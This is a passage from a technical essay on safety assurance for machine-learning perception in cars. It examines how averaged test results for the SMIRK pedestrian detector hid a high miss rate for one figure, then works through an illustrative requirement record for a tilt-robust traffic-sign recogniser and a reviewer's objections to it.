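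| Identify pedestrians whatever their size in the picture | A formal inspection of the requirements | Adults and children at different distances |
| Identify pedestrians whatever their appearance | The same inspection | Eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, in casual, business or work clothes |

The safety case records where each requirement came from, but that doesn't show the requirement is right. The claim that the label stays the same hardly needs evidence here, since a pedestrian in a different coat is still a pedestrian, but the choice of ranges does. SMIRK's designers excluded people who are sitting or lying on the road, although someone who has fallen over is still a pedestrian and cannot easily get out of the way. The designers used Swedish accident statistics to guide the mix of ages and sexes in the data. For example, men account for 57% of pedestrian deaths and 50% of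 the pictures. They could have used statistics on people lying in the road to check the decision about pose in the same way.

The evidence on appearance comes from a well-designed test. The network trained on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in a business suit. The independent testers used three figures it had never seen: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. On its own, the network missed only 165 pedestrians in more than 90,000 pictures taken within 50 metres.

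SMIRK also has an anomaly detector that rejects objects unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. With the detector on, misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The published results are broken down into men, women and children, and the worker is the only man in the test data. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were pictures of him, 203 were of the child and 13 were of the businesswoman. Each of the three appears in about a third of the pictures, so SMIRK missed the worker in 8–9% of his pictures within 50 metres.

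The safety case allows SMIRK to miss at most 7% of pedestrians at that distance. SMIRK passed because its average miss rate over all three figures was 3.2%. The requirement on appearance sets no rate, so nobody had to count the worker separately, and the discussion of the robustness results concentrates on children. A rate for each figure would have exposed the problem, along with a conflict in the design, because the detector rejects what is unfamiliar while the requirement is that unfamiliar clothes make no difference. In the simulated driving tests, SMIRK braked for the worker every time, but he appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios. The testers ran each scenario twice, once as written and once with small random changes.

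SMIRK's main safety requirement also covers sensitivity, because the car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The testers checked the "only if" half with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which are easy to tell apart from people. A scarecrow or a life-size advertising figure would be a harder test.

### A complete record for one requirement

A record for a single requirement can be short if each field has a definite entry. The example below, on camera roll for the traffic-sign recogniser, uses only illustrative figures. The evidence about the right answer and the range supports the AMLAS claim that the requirement is valid, and the test of the component supports the claim that the model meets it.

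| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transformation and range | The picture of the sign turns by up to 10° either way, measured from the upright sign. The recogniser must give the same name in at least 995 of every 1,000 pairs of upright and turned pictures. |
| Condition | A person can name the sign in the upright picture. |
| Source of the knowledge | Road design manual: bends banked by up to 7% tilt the car by 4°. Camera supplier: mounting errors reach 1°. Maintenance crews: posts lean by up to 3°. The total of 8° is rounded up to 10°. |
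| Evidence that the right answer holds | Three experts named 600 pictures of different signs, turned by random angles within the range and mixed with 200 upright ones. No name changed, so the rate of changed answers is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. |
| Evidence that the range covers the domain | The team measured the lean of every detected sign in 400 new drives. Two drives included a sign beyond 10°, so the share of such drives is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. |
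| Evidence that the component complies | Version 3.2 changed its answer on 4 of 2,000 pairs, so its failure rate is below 0.46% with 95% confidence. |
| Known exceptions | Signs on bent posts, signs hanging from one bolt, and temporary arrows that road crews set by hand. The car uses its map instead. |
| Paired sensitivity requirement | A tester replaces the "keep right" arrow with the "turn right" arrow and turns the picture by up to 10°. The answer must change to "turn right" in at least 995 of every 1,000 pairs. |
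| Events that reopen the record | A new country or sign catalogue, a new vehicle type or camera mount, a retrained network, or a month in which more than 2% of drives include a sign beyond 10°. |

### How a reviewer would attack it

A reviewer could object that the testers rotated a cropped picture, whereas a tilted camera rotates the whole frame before the car's software crops the sign. A square sign rotated by 10° needs a box about 16% wider and taller, so it fills only about three quarters of the crop and appears smaller in the recogniser's input. The team can answer by rotating whole frames, cropping them again and repeating the test.

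A team that applies the condition after seeing which pictures the recogniser got wrong can use it to excuse failures. Suppose the team began with 2,150 pairs and dropped 150 because nobody could name the sign. If the recogniser failed on all 150, its failure rate would be 7.2% over the full set, compared with 0.2% over the remaining 2,000. People who have not seen the recogniser's answers should decide which pictures to drop, and the record should state how many they dropped and how the recogniser did on them.

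The sources of tilt add up to 8°, but the list may be incomplete. A car with one side on a 12-centimetre kerb tilts by about 4° if its left and right wheels are 1.6 metres apart, which brings the total to over 12°. The team could widen the range to 13°, since the arrows on the signs are far enough apart to allow it. It could also exclude cars on kerbs and explain why misreading a sign there does no harm. Another doubt is that the road manual describes roads built to its rules, and many mountain roads are older. Measurements on older mountain roads would settle this better than further documents.

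Because the angles were random, only about 60 of the experts' 600 pictures are tilted between 9° and 10°, close to the limit. Even with no changes among those 60, the rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Reading a tilted sign presumably gets no easier as the tilt grows, so the team can turn every picture by exactly 10° one way or the other. It should also use plenty of round signs with arrows, because they lack the edges that show how far a triangular or rectangular sign leans.

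If the car's own software found the signs in the recordings, it may have missed the ones that leaned most, which would make the share beyond 10° look too small. People need to watch perhaps 40 of the drives in full, chosen at random, and mark every sign. The reviewer should also ask how many cars made the 400 drives. If there was only one, every drive had the same mounting error, and the recordings don't show how much that error varies between cars.

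The weak point in the evidence about the component is that software rotated the test pictures. This adds blur, and the recogniser may have been trained on pictures rotated by the same program. The team can mount the camera on a bracket, photograph 300 real signs both upright and tilted by 10°, and compare the failure rate with the one in the record. The result also applies only to version 3.2. Even a new random seed can change a network's response, so each new version has to pass the test again.

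A list of exceptions may be short only because nobody searched for more. Each sign can be tilted by up to 10°, so two designs could be confused if rotating one by 20° or less makes it look like the other. A program can rotate every drawing in the sign catalogue through that range and report the closest match with a different name. The same search answers the objection that the testers may have picked an easy pair for the sensitivity requirement. If no other pair comes as close under rotation as the "keep right" and "turn right" arrows, they tested the hardest pair.

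The reviewer should also ask how the car detects that a sign is an exception. Under the record, the car relies on the map for signs on bent posts, but the recogniser receives only a crop and may classify these signs confidently. The system therefore needs a separate measurement of the sign's lean, taken from its post or edges, and a rule that rejects any sign leaning more than 10°. The team must test that rule too.

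Listing the events that should reopen the record only helps if someone hears about them when they happen. A supplier may change the camera bracket, or a sales team may offer the recogniser to a motorcycle maker, without telling the people who wrote the requirement. A motorcycle can lean by 45° in a bend, and from that angle a "keep right" sign can look exactly like a "turn right" sign. Retraining cannot teach the recogniser to tell identical images apart, so it would need the lean angle from another sensor. The record should name a person responsible for each event, and the company's approval form for new vehicles and parts should require that person's signature.
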